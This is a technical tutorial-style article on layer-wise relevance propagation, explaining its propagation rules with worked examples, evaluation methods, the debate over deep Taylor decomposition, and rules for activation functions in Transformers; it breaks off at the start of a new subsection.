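# Layer-wise relevance propagation: choosing rules for each layer type, and the unsettled case of Transformer attention

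## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. A neural network is a chain of layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds them up and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. An image classifier takes in pixel values at the bottom and outputs one score per class at the top. The weights do little to explain why a particular photograph got a high score for "rooster". VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million of them, as Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. LRP leaves the trained network unchanged and divides the score among the photograph's pixels. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and a word in a sentence or a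 neuron inside the network can have relevance too.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it by a set of constraints rather than a single formula, and noted that algorithms satisfying those constraints can produce different results. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and anyone who applies it has to choose a propagation rule (a formula for dividing relevance) for each kind of layer.

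### One output score for one input

LRP explains a single number f(x), the score of one class for one input x. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes the result for a text classifier as one relevance value per input variable for each possible class, positive where the input supports the class and negative where it counts against it. The same input therefore has as many explanations as there are classes. In Bach and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the blank space at the top of an open "4" had positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there.

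Classifiers usually end with a softmax, a function that turns the class scores into probabilities. Practitioners usually explain the score before the softmax. The probability of "rooster" also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so it has a different explanation from the "rooster" score.

In a linear model, f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, the relevance of input i is its contribution to the score, w_i x_i. This is zero when the feature is absent. It differs from the weight w_i, which is the same for every photograph and measures how strongly the score would react to a change in the input. LRP extends this way of assigning relevance to networks with many nonlinear layers by applying it one layer at a time.

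### The backward pass

Some notation is necessary here. Let x_i be the activation (the output value) of neuron i in some layer, and w_ij the weight that connects it to neuron j in the layer above. Then

z_ij = x_i w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

x_j = g(z_j)

where z_ij is the contribution of i to j, b_j is the bias (a constant that neuron j adds whatever the input is) and g is the nonlinear function. The most common choice for g is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums by zero.

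After an ordinary forward pass, LRP starts at the output neuron of the chosen class and sets its relevance to f(x). Every neuron j then divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron i that feeds several neurons above adds up what it gets from each of them:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Applying this general redistribution formula layer by layer carries relevance back to the inputs. Most named rules for linear layers keep its form and change only what counts as a contribution, for instance by ignoring negative ones.

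The constraint behind it is conservation. The total relevance should be the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_d R_d

with d running over the inputs. Bach and colleagues in fact impose something stricter, namely that each single neuron hands down exactly as much as it received. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out of it. Conservation gives relevance its unit: if the score is 10 and a pixel has relevance 2, that pixel accounts for a fifth of the score.

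### A network worked by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, three hidden neurons with ReLU, and one output neuron without a bias.

| Hidden neuron | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Bias | Sum z | After ReLU | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| h₃ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The output is 2·3 + 1·4 + 3·0 = 10, which is the relevance to divide among the hidden neurons. They contributed 6, 4 and 0, so these are their relevances.

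In the lower layer, the contributions at h₁ are 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 3. Input x₁ therefore gets 4/3 of h₁'s 6 units of relevance, which is 8, and x₂ gets −1/3, which is −2. At h₂ the contributions are 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias, so x₁ gets 2 of h₂'s 4 units and x₂ gets 1. Neuron h₃ has no relevance to pass on. In total, x₁ has relevance 8 + 2 = 10 and x₂ has −2 + 1 = −1.

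The negative value makes sense because x₂ lowers h₁, which subtracts 2 from the output, and raises h₂, which adds 1. The two relevances add up to 9, but the score was 10.

### Absorbed relevance

The missing unit of relevance went to the bias of h₂. A bias is part of the sum z_j, so it receives a proportional share of the neuron's relevance, but that share goes no further down because the bias has no input behind it. Summing the formula over a neuron's inputs gives the total relevance they receive, R_j (1 − b_j / z_j), which for h₂ is 4 · (1 − 1/4) = 3. When b_j and z_j have opposite signs, the factor in parentheses is larger than one, and the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues describe the bias as absorbing or injecting relevance.

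How serious this is depends partly on how the relevance is counted. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows Bach and colleagues in treating a bias as one more neuron with a constant activation of one. The total is then still 10, but one unit goes to the bias instead of the inputs. The alternatives are to spread the bias's share equally over the inputs (here this would give 10.5 and −0.5) or to leave the bias out of the division. Spreading it restores the sum over the inputs but credits them with the bias's contribution.

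A stabiliser also absorbs relevance. If two contributions of 100 and −99.9 nearly cancel, then z_j = 0.1, and one unit of relevance turns into messages of 1000 and −999. To prevent such large messages, Bach and colleagues add a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator. The messages shrink and no longer add up to R_j, because the stabiliser absorbs the difference. With a very large ε, it absorbs almost all the relevance.

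### Gradient×Input as a propagation rule

Gradient×Input, a much simpler attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input: R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Its definition uses no layers or propagation rules, but *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rewrite it as a propagation rule, which makes it possible to inspect the method layer by layer.

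Let x_i be the inputs of some layer and y_j its outputs, and apply the definition to both, so that also R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j. The chain rule of calculus links the two derivatives:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (∂f/∂y_j)

Multiply both sides by x_i and replace ∂f/∂y_j by R(y_j)/y_j. The result is

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) (x_i / y_j) R(y_j)

with the convention that 0/0 = 0. For a ReLU neuron with a positive sum, the derivative ∂y_j/∂x_i is just the weight w_ij and the formula becomes the general redistribution formula above. The worked example confirms it. The derivative of the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5 with respect to x₁ and 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1 with respect to x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives 10 and −1 again.

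Relevance is conserved across the whole network if Σ_i R(x_i) = Σ_j R(y_j) for every component. By the formula, this holds whenever each output satisfies Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i = y_j. Linear layers without bias and ReLUs meet this condition. The product y = x₁x₂ violates it, because each factor gets the full relevance of y and the total doubles. This will matter for Transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply computed quantities with each other.

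Gradient×Input can also go wrong because the gradient is noisy in deep networks. Samek, Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, on which VGG-16's gradient for "barbell" changes far more quickly than the "barbell" score. An explanation that multiplies by this gradient is noisy too, even where it satisfies conservation exactly.

### Expanding a layer around a reference point

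A propagation rule can also come from a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a complicated function by a linear one near a chosen point. To first order,

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x̃)

The point x̃ is the reference point. If f(x̃) = 0, the classifier is undecided there, and the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. Each term then measures how much its input adds relative to the undecided state.

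This expansion works badly for a whole deep network. The undecided point should be near x, but Bach and colleagues warn that a nearby search can end at an image that looks the same as the original to a person, and the difference between the two then explains nothing. The expansion is much easier for a single neuron, because an active ReLU neuron is linear and the expansion has no error as long as the reference point stays in the active range. Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind several of the named rules, therefore expands each layer separately.

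The terms still depend on the choice of reference point. Neuron h₁ of the example computes 2x₁ − x₂, which is 3 at the input (2, 1). With the origin as reference point, the two terms are 4 and −1, the same as before. The point (0.5, 1) is also a zero of this neuron and is closer to the input. With this reference point, the terms are 3 and 0, so x₁ receives all the relevance.

Any term in a layer's expansion that does not multiply an input acts like a bias. Achtibat and colleagues use this to extend the idea that biases absorb relevance to nonlinear layers that have no bias parameter.

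### Many divisions conserve relevance

Here are four ways to divide the 6 units at h₁:

| Division | To x₁ | To x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contributions | 8 | −2 |
| Expansion around (0.5, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| In proportion to absolute contributions | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 |

Every row sums to 6, so conservation alone cannot determine which division to use. The rows even differ on whether x₂ counted for or against the output. Bach and colleagues illustrated this problem with the absolute-value division, which in a linear classifier gives every input the sign of the overall score. No input can then count against a positive prediction, which is implausible for most classification problems. They suggest additional constraints, for example that when two positive contributions make up a positive sum with positive relevance, the larger should not get the smaller share. Such constraints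 rule out some divisions but do not determine the exact amounts.

Achtibat and colleagues also ask for faithfulness, meaning that a decomposition should approximate the original function's behaviour as closely as possible. Few would object to this, but applying it requires a way to measure faithfulness. Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of what an explanation is or which axioms it must satisfy. In practice, researchers compare rules by experiment.

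### Three kinds of test

A perturbation test removes inputs in order of relevance and records how the output score changes. If the relevances are right, the score should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are. Ali and colleagues also run a version that adds features instead. Bach and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits with pixel values between −1 and 1, and removed a pixel by flipping its sign. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance made the score of the correct digit drop sharply, while flipping those with relevance near zero lowered it only slowly. They admit that digits are a mildly favourable case for their method.

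They also name the main difficulty, which is that something has to replace the removed input. A grey box may hide a flower, but it hardly hides a grey road or a koala's fur. The substitute can also create visual artefacts, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues note about occlusion, and networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. The score may therefore fall because the image is unusual, not because evidence was removed. Perturbation tests also use only the order of the relevances, so doubling every value in an explanation would not change the result.

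The leave-one-out score of input i is the change in output when that input alone is removed, f(x) − f(x without i). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this score as the reference for what LRP should approximate. The score depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it, so it satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. In a purely linear network, it equals the relevance. In the ReLU example, it equals the relevance for x₂ but not for x₁. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 10 to 11, which gives a score of −1, the same as its relevance. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output only to 5, which gives a score of 5 against a relevance of 10, because h₁ stops at zero instead of going negative and the previously inactive h₃ becomes active.

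It is not obvious that either the relevance or the leave-one-out score is wrong there. Leave-one-out scores have their own problems when inputs act together. You et al. give the example of the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, where removing any factor reduces the product by 24, so the three scores add up to 72. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Leave-one-out scores also have the substitution problem, and computing them takes one forward pass per input.

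Testing for agreement with a known location avoids removal. The experimenter measures how much relevance falls where the evidence is thought to be, such as inside an object's outline, but the model may rely on evidence elsewhere. Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. A correct explanation of that model would assign relevance to the tag and fail the test. Bach and colleagues rejected object outlines for their digits on similar grounds, since the empty space to the left of a "3" is evidence that it is not an "8". Synthetic data with planted evidence reduces the problem, but only if the trained network uses that evidence.

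The tests can also favor different methods. You et al. report that, of two LRP variants for Transformers, one does better when inputs are deleted or inserted in order of relevance, while the other agrees more closely with leave-one-out scores.

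## Rules for linear and convolutional layers

Most of the named propagation rules specify how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in linear layers, which compute the weighted sums z_j. Conservation alone does not determine this division. The table lists the eight common rules, all of which appear in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of an explanation package for the programming language Julia. The notation w⁺ means max(0, w) and w⁻ means min(0, w), and likewise for z. Sums run over the inputs of neuron j.

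| Rule | Fraction of R_j that goes to input i |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j |
| ε-rule | z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) |
| γ-rule | x_i (w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ x_i (w_ij + γw_ij⁺) |
| αβ-rule | α · z_ij⁺ / Σ z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ z_ij⁻, with α − β = 1 |
| z⁺-rule | x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ x_i w_ij⁺ |
| Flat rule | 1 / n_j, where n_j is the number of inputs |
| w²-rule | w_ij² / Σ w_ij² |
| z^B-rule | (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻), for inputs between l_i and h_i |

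The general redistribution formula is usually called LRP-0. Bach and colleagues introduced it, along with the ε-rule and the αβ-rule. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived the z⁺-, w²- and z^B-rules in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

The table omits biases except where z_j contains them, and their treatment varies by source. Julia-XAI adds b_j + γb_j⁺ to the denominator of the γ-rule, while Montavon and colleagues add only the positive part of the bias to the denominators of the z⁺- and z^B-rules.

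### A convolution is a linear layer with shared weights

In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each output is therefore also a weighted sum, but only of the values in one small patch, and every position uses the same weights.

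Suppose a convolutional layer applies the filter (1, −1) to a row of four pixels. Its outputs are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄. This is a linear layer with weights (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so the formulas in the table apply unchanged. Pixel x₂ feeds two outputs, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from both. Only the flat rule needs some care, because its n_j must count just the two inputs under the filter. The zeros stand for missing connections, and counting them would spread each output's relevance over the whole image.

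The same code works for linear and convolutional layers. Montavon and colleagues' algorithms run the layer forward with the rule's weights, divide each R_j by the result, send the quotients back through the same weights and multiply by the inputs. LRP-0 uses the original weights w, the γ-rule uses w + γw⁺, and the z⁺-rule uses w⁺. The z^B-rule combines three such passes, one each for the pixels, their lower bounds and their upper bounds.

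Practitioners still often choose different rules for convolutional and fully connected layers. Arras, Osman and Samek's *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) treats both as weighted linear connections, but some of the configurations it tests use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-only rule elsewhere.

The choice of rule depends on what surrounds a layer. Convolutional layers inside a network usually receive non-negative inputs because they follow ReLUs, whereas preprocessed pixel values are often negative. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) argue that separating positive from negative contributions suits filters that respond to local features and sit between ReLUs. They also point out that the αβ-rule assumes positive activations, but class scores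 at the output are not guaranteed to be positive.

### Eight divisions of the same relevance

An example neuron has inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −2) and no bias. The contributions are 2, 1 and −2, which sum to 1. The neuron's relevance is also 1, and for the z^B-rule every input lies between 0 and 2.

| Rule | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ | Total | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
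| ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.43 | 0.71 | −1.14 | 1 | 3.29 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| z⁺ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| w² | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| z^B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ε-rule fails to conserve relevance here. The other rules give the same total, but the relevance assigned to x₃ ranges from −2 to 0.67 depending on the rule. The neuron is the same in every row, so these differences come only from the rule. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses the same design on a larger scale, applying the ε-, z⁺-, γ- and αβ-rules to one fixed graph network.

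### Cancellation, and what ε does about it

LRP-0 can turn one unit of relevance into three positive and two negative units. In general, it multiplies the absolute relevance of neuron j by Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j|, which can grow without limit as z_j approaches zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists this instability for the rule.

Such extreme messages are less common than one might expect from the formula. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 amounts to Gradient×Input, which multiplies by the activation, so a neuron with a small sum also has little relevance to pass down. Extreme messages appear when a weakly active neuron has a lot of relevance, for instance because the layer above used the flat rule. Gradient noise remains in either case, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that the ε-rule's explanations of deep models are almost as noisy as those of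 LRP-0.

The ε-rule multiplies all the relevance a neuron passes to its inputs by the same factor, |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). With ε = 0.25, this factor is 0.8 for the example neuron, 0.98 for a neuron with a sum of 10 and 0.29 for one with a sum of 0.1. The stabiliser absorbs the remaining relevance. The rule therefore weakens neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, but it doesn't change the proportions within each neuron, which stay at 2 : 1 : −2 in the example.

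Julia-XAI's default for ε is 0.000001, which makes a difference only for sums very close to zero. Its formula adds ε to the denominator whatever the sign of z_j. This is fine for positive sums, but when z_j is negative it can move the denominator towards zero, so the version in the table gives ε the same sign as z_j.

### Favouring positive contributions

The γ-rule enlarges the positive weights before dividing. In the example, γ = 0.25 changes the contributions to 2.5, 1.25 and −2 and raises their sum from 1 to 1.75. This sum is the denominator, so the messages become smaller. The relevance of x₃ is −2 / (1 + 3γ), which shrinks from −2 at γ = 0 to −0.5 at γ = 1 and −0.06 at γ = 10. The γ-rule therefore covers the range from LRP-0 to the z⁺-rule.

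This only works if the inputs are not negative. Suppose a neuron has inputs (−2, −3) and weights (1, −1). Its contributions are −2 and 3, so the neuron is active with a sum of 1. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive weight, which also doubles the negative contribution. The denominator becomes −4 + 3 = −1, so both inputs get relevance of the wrong sign. At γ = 0.5, the denominator is zero.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalised version that accounts for the sign of each input. It enlarges positive contributions when the neuron's sum is positive and negative contributions when the sum is negative. In the example with γ = 1, the contributions become −2 and 6, and the relevances are −0.5 and 1.5. Julia-XAI offers this version for leaky ReLUs, which let part of a negative sum through.

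The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, dividing α units of relevance among the positive ones and −β units among the negative ones. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe the negative share as "counter-relevance" that goes to inputs in proportion to their inhibitory effect. Some researchers, including Kohlbrenner and colleagues, write the constraint as α + β = 1 instead of α − β = 1, which puts the minus sign into β.

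Under the αβ rule, a neuron with one unit of relevance passes down at most α + β units in absolute terms, however closely its contributions cancel. But the amount of negative relevance no longer depends on how strong the negative evidence was. If the contributions were 2, 1 and −0.01, LRP-0 would give x₃ about −0.003, but α = 2 and β = 1 would still give it −1. If a neuron has no negative contributions, no input receives the −1 unit, so the inputs get two units in total instead of one unless the software handles this case separately.

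With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive part remains, and for non-negative inputs this is the z⁺-rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that *Excitation Backprop*, a method from a different group, divides relevance the same way. Implementations differ when inputs can be negative. A negative input with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, and Julia-XAI's z⁺-rule counts it, but Montavon and colleagues' formula ignores it.

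The z⁺-rule cannot amplify relevance, because all its fractions lie between 0 and 1. It also discards all negative contributions. In the example, x₃ receives zero relevance, even though setting it to zero would triple the neuron's output. The rule would divide one unit of relevance the same way if x₃ were not connected to the neuron.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how such choices affect explanations of image classifiers. They calculated the share of positive relevance that fell inside the labelled object's bounding box and corrected for the box's size, so that an explanation spread evenly over the image scores 1. The table shows their results for using a single rule in all layers.

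| Rule in every layer | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC images | VGG-16, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.84 | 1.70 |

LRP-0 does best on CaffeNet but poorly on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the poor result to VGG-16's greater depth (21 layers, against 13 in CaffeNet). They also note that the αβ-rule tends to mark every object in a picture (positive-only rules respond weakly to the choice of class), which is a bigger drawback on Pascal VOC, where pictures often show several classes. The comparison used different images for each network, so it can't separate these causes. In both columns α = 2 beats α = 1, so keeping some negative relevance seems to help on this measure.

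### Rules for pixels

LRP-0 and most of its variants multiply by the input, so an input of zero gets no relevance. That makes sense inside a ReLU network, where zero means a neuron is inactive, but zero has no such meaning for a pixel. If black is coded as 0, a black pixel gets no relevance even when the classifier depends on it being black. Recoding black as −1 and adjusting the biases to keep the network's outputs the same gives the pixel relevance.

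The flat, w²- and z^B-rules avoid this problem. The flat and w²-rules ignore the input values, and the z^B-rule uses only a pixel's distances from its bounds, and the bounds shift with the coding. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note this invariance for the flat and z^B-rules, which researchers mostly apply to the first layer.

These rules also change what positive relevance means. In the example, x₃ lowers the neuron's output, but the w²-rule gives it two thirds of the relevance because its weight is the largest in absolute value. The z^B-rule gives x₃ a relevance of 0.4. The input could have been as high as 2, which would have lowered the output more, so the rule counts its actual value of 1 as a positive contribution.

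The flat rule gives relevance even to an input whose weight is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a general weakness of LRP, since under some rules a feature with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The flat rule also conflicts with implementation invariance, because adding a connection with weight zero leaves the function unchanged but alters how the rule divides the relevance. The rule makes more sense for passing relevance from a first-layer neuron to its whole patch than for assigning relevance to single pixels.

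Montavon and colleagues compared the w²- and z^B-rules on images that showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. A network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons had to detect the lower-valued digit. Both rules put most of the relevance on the correct digit, and both gave blurred explanations. The z^B-rule's explanations were complete and well aligned with the strokes, while the w²-rule's were not perfectly aligned. These are judgements by eye on a small network, but they are consistent with the w²-rule dividing a neuron's relevance without using pixel values.

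### Deriving the z⁺-rule

Deep Taylor decomposition derives several of these rules from reference points. Assume that neuron j is active, that its bias is zero or negative, and that its relevance is its output times a positive constant c_j:

R_j(x) = c_j (Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

The reference point x̃ should be a place where this relevance is zero. To find one, start at the actual input x and move in some direction v, so that x̃ = x − t·v. The sum reaches zero at

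t = z_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

The neuron is linear between x and x̃, so the terms of the first-order expansion, c_j w_ij (x_i − x̃_i), add up to exactly R_j. Inserting x_i − x̃_i = t·v_i and c_j z_j = R_j gives the relevance of each input:

R_i = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i v_i w_ij) R_j

This is a propagation rule for any direction v that leads to a zero. The constant c_j no longer appears in it explicitly.

For the z⁺-rule, let v_i = x_i where the weight is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere. Moving in this direction shrinks the inputs that support the neuron and leaves the others unchanged. Once the supporting inputs are all zero, only negative contributions and the non-positive bias remain, so the sum must have reached zero along the way, without any input becoming negative. With this v, the general formula becomes the z⁺-rule, x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ x_i w_ij⁺. For the example neuron, t is 1/3 and the reference point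 is (1.33, 0.67, 1). x₃ keeps its value there, so it gets no relevance.

Other directions lead to other rules:

| Rule | Direction v_i | Reference point in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | x_i | (0, 0, 0) |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.25 x_i where w_ij > 0, else x_i | (0.57, 0.29, 0.43) |
| z⁺ | x_i where w_ij > 0, else 0 | (1.33, 0.67, 1) |
| w² | w_ij | (1.83, 0.83, 1.33) |
| z^B | x_i − l_i where w_ij > 0, x_i − h_i where w_ij < 0 | (1.6, 0.8, 1.2) |

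Montavon and colleagues choose among the directions based on the input domain, the set of values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real numbers, they take the nearest zero, which gives the w²-rule. Inputs that come from a ReLU are never negative, but the nearest zero may have negative coordinates. For example, with weights (1, 1) and inputs (2, 0), the nearest zero is (1, −1). The z⁺-rule keeps the reference point non-negative, and the z^B-rule keeps it within the range of pixel values.

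In a deep network, treating c_j as constant needs justification, because a hidden neuron's relevance depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues argue that if the layer above used the z⁺-rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends only weakly on the activations, so the factor is roughly constant. Relevance in the next layer down then has the same form, and the argument repeats until the input. They also trained a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below, and it produced explanations of similar quality on handwritten digits.

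### How far the reference point constrains the rule

The input domain does not single out the z⁺-rule, because for non-negative inputs the path that LRP-0 takes to the origin also stays in the domain. A separate requirement that no relevance be negative excludes LRP-0. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement amounts to assuming a model without contradictory evidence. The z⁺-rule ignores negative evidence because its derivation assumes there is none. Even this assumption does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs, since Montavon and colleagues also point out that giving the whole score to the first pixel would satisfy it.

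For the example neuron, expanding around a suitable point can produce any three relevances that sum to 1. That point is x̃_i = x_i − R_i / w_i, where the neuron's output is zero. The flat rule's equal shares come from the point (1.67, 0.67, 1.17), and the shares for α = 2 and β = 1 come from (0.67, 0.33, 0.5). Requiring non-negative coordinates only rules out giving x₁ more than 2, x₂ more than 1 or x₃ less than −2.

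*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) makes a broader case against the theory. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. A first-order expansion is only reliable if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. The paper proves that expanding one layer at a time does not relax this condition. Each layer's reference point must lie in a region where the whole remaining network, up to the output, is linear. But the rules find each reference point from the weights of one neuron, which does not guarantee that the point lies in the required region.

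To test this, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and calculated the reference points for 1,000 random inputs. If a reference point lies in the right region, the network has the same gradient there as at the input. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the points. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the reference point as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. The other rules they tested also failed to give matching gradients for all the points.

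An untrained network of this size is enough to show that the condition can fail, which was their only aim. It gives little evidence of how often the condition fails in a trained classifier, or how much the failures distort an explanation. They expect deeper networks to be worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Their other argument concerns what happens if the reference points do satisfy the condition. Suppose they stay fixed while the input moves within its region. The layer-wise expansion then reduces to

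R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With the origin as reference point and R(0) = 0, this is Gradient×Input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

If the reference points instead move with the input, how they move affects the result. Expanding the next layer down requires the derivative of the relevance above it, which depends on how x̃ changes with x. For example, a neuron with activation a = 2 and reference point ã = 1 has relevance a − ã = 1. The derivative of this relevance with respect to a is 1 if ã is always 1, 1/2 if ã = a/2, and 0 if ã = a²/4. All three choices give the neuron the same relevance at a = 2 but pass different amounts down. Since the theory does not restrict how reference points move, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it could justify any explanation and is therefore "clearly insufficient."

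The practical rules do not use this freedom, because they treat the factor c_j as constant and so drop that derivative. The theory's best defence is therefore Montavon and colleagues' earlier argument that c_j changes only weakly. Sixt and Landgraf answer that c_j can be constant at most locally, as long as the reference points stay in the input's linear region, and their experiment shows that these points often lie outside it. Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but they say each layer would then add higher-order derivatives whose behaviour nobody understands.

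One could also defend the rules by their results. The CLEVR-XAI study tested a network that answers questions about synthetic scenes and found that the α = 1, β = 0 rule highlights the right objects. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same type and confirmed this, but the explanation hardly changed when they explained a wrong answer instead.

This doesn't invalidate the formulas. LRP-0, the ε-rule and the αβ-rule are older than the theory, and the z⁺-rule conserves relevance whether or not its reference point is legitimate. Researchers, including Achtibat and colleagues, have also kept using Taylor expansions to design rules. But a derivation by deep Taylor decomposition is weak evidence that a rule describes a network correctly, because one could derive a different rule just as well by choosing a suitable reference point.

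## Activation functions, pooling and skip connections

Besides linear layers, a network contains activation functions, layers that pool neighbouring values and, in most modern designs, additions that merge two branches. Each needs its own propagation rule.

### The identity rule

An activation function turns each sum z_j into one output, x_j = g(z_j). Because each output has only one input, Achtibat and colleagues assign all of the output's relevance to that input. They apply the same rule, called the identity rule, to every other element-wise operation with a single input. Zennit, an LRP package for PyTorch, calls this rule "Pass" in its documentation, *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*.

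For ReLU, the identity rule gives the same result as treating the activation and the linear layer before it as one unit, as the redistribution formula has done so far. In the first worked example, neuron h₁ had a sum of 3, an output of 3 and a relevance of 6. The ReLU passes the 6 units to the sum, and the linear layer divides them into 8 and −2, as before. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, so it normally has no relevance to pass on. It can receive relevance only from a rule that ignores activations, such as the flat rule, and the identity rule then passes that relevance on to inputs that had no effect.

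Gradient×Input agrees with the identity rule for ReLU but not for GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in Transformers:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both functions are close to z for large positive sums and close to zero for large negative ones. In between they dip below zero, GELU to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28.

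Gradient×Input, written as a propagation rule, multiplies the relevance at an activation function g with input z by z · g′(z) / g(z). This factor is 1 for an active ReLU. For GELU it is 1.11 at z = 2, 0.43 at z = −0.5 and −1.91 at z = −1.5, so relevance is not conserved and can change sign. The identity rule conserves relevance by keeping the factor at 1.

The change of sign reflects GELU's actual slope, which is negative to the left of its minimum near z = −0.75, so a higher sum there gives a lower output. The identity rule ignores this slope and treats GELU as if it multiplied z by a fixed fraction. This also makes the rule easy to implement, by computing the fraction g(z)/z, treating it as a constant in the backward pass and running ordinary Gradient×Input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) implement LRP as a modified Gradient×Input of this kind in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based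 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The only special case is z = 0, where the fraction is 0/0 and has the limit 1/2 for both functions.

The identity rule is now common for these activations. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses it for SiLU in state space models, a type of sequence model, and *HiLRP* (2026) uses it for GELU in vision Transformers. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations for Transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks that contain these activations. The identity rule doesn't cover gates that multiply two separately computed signals, because these gates have two inputs.

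### Negative activations in the γ- and z⁺-rules

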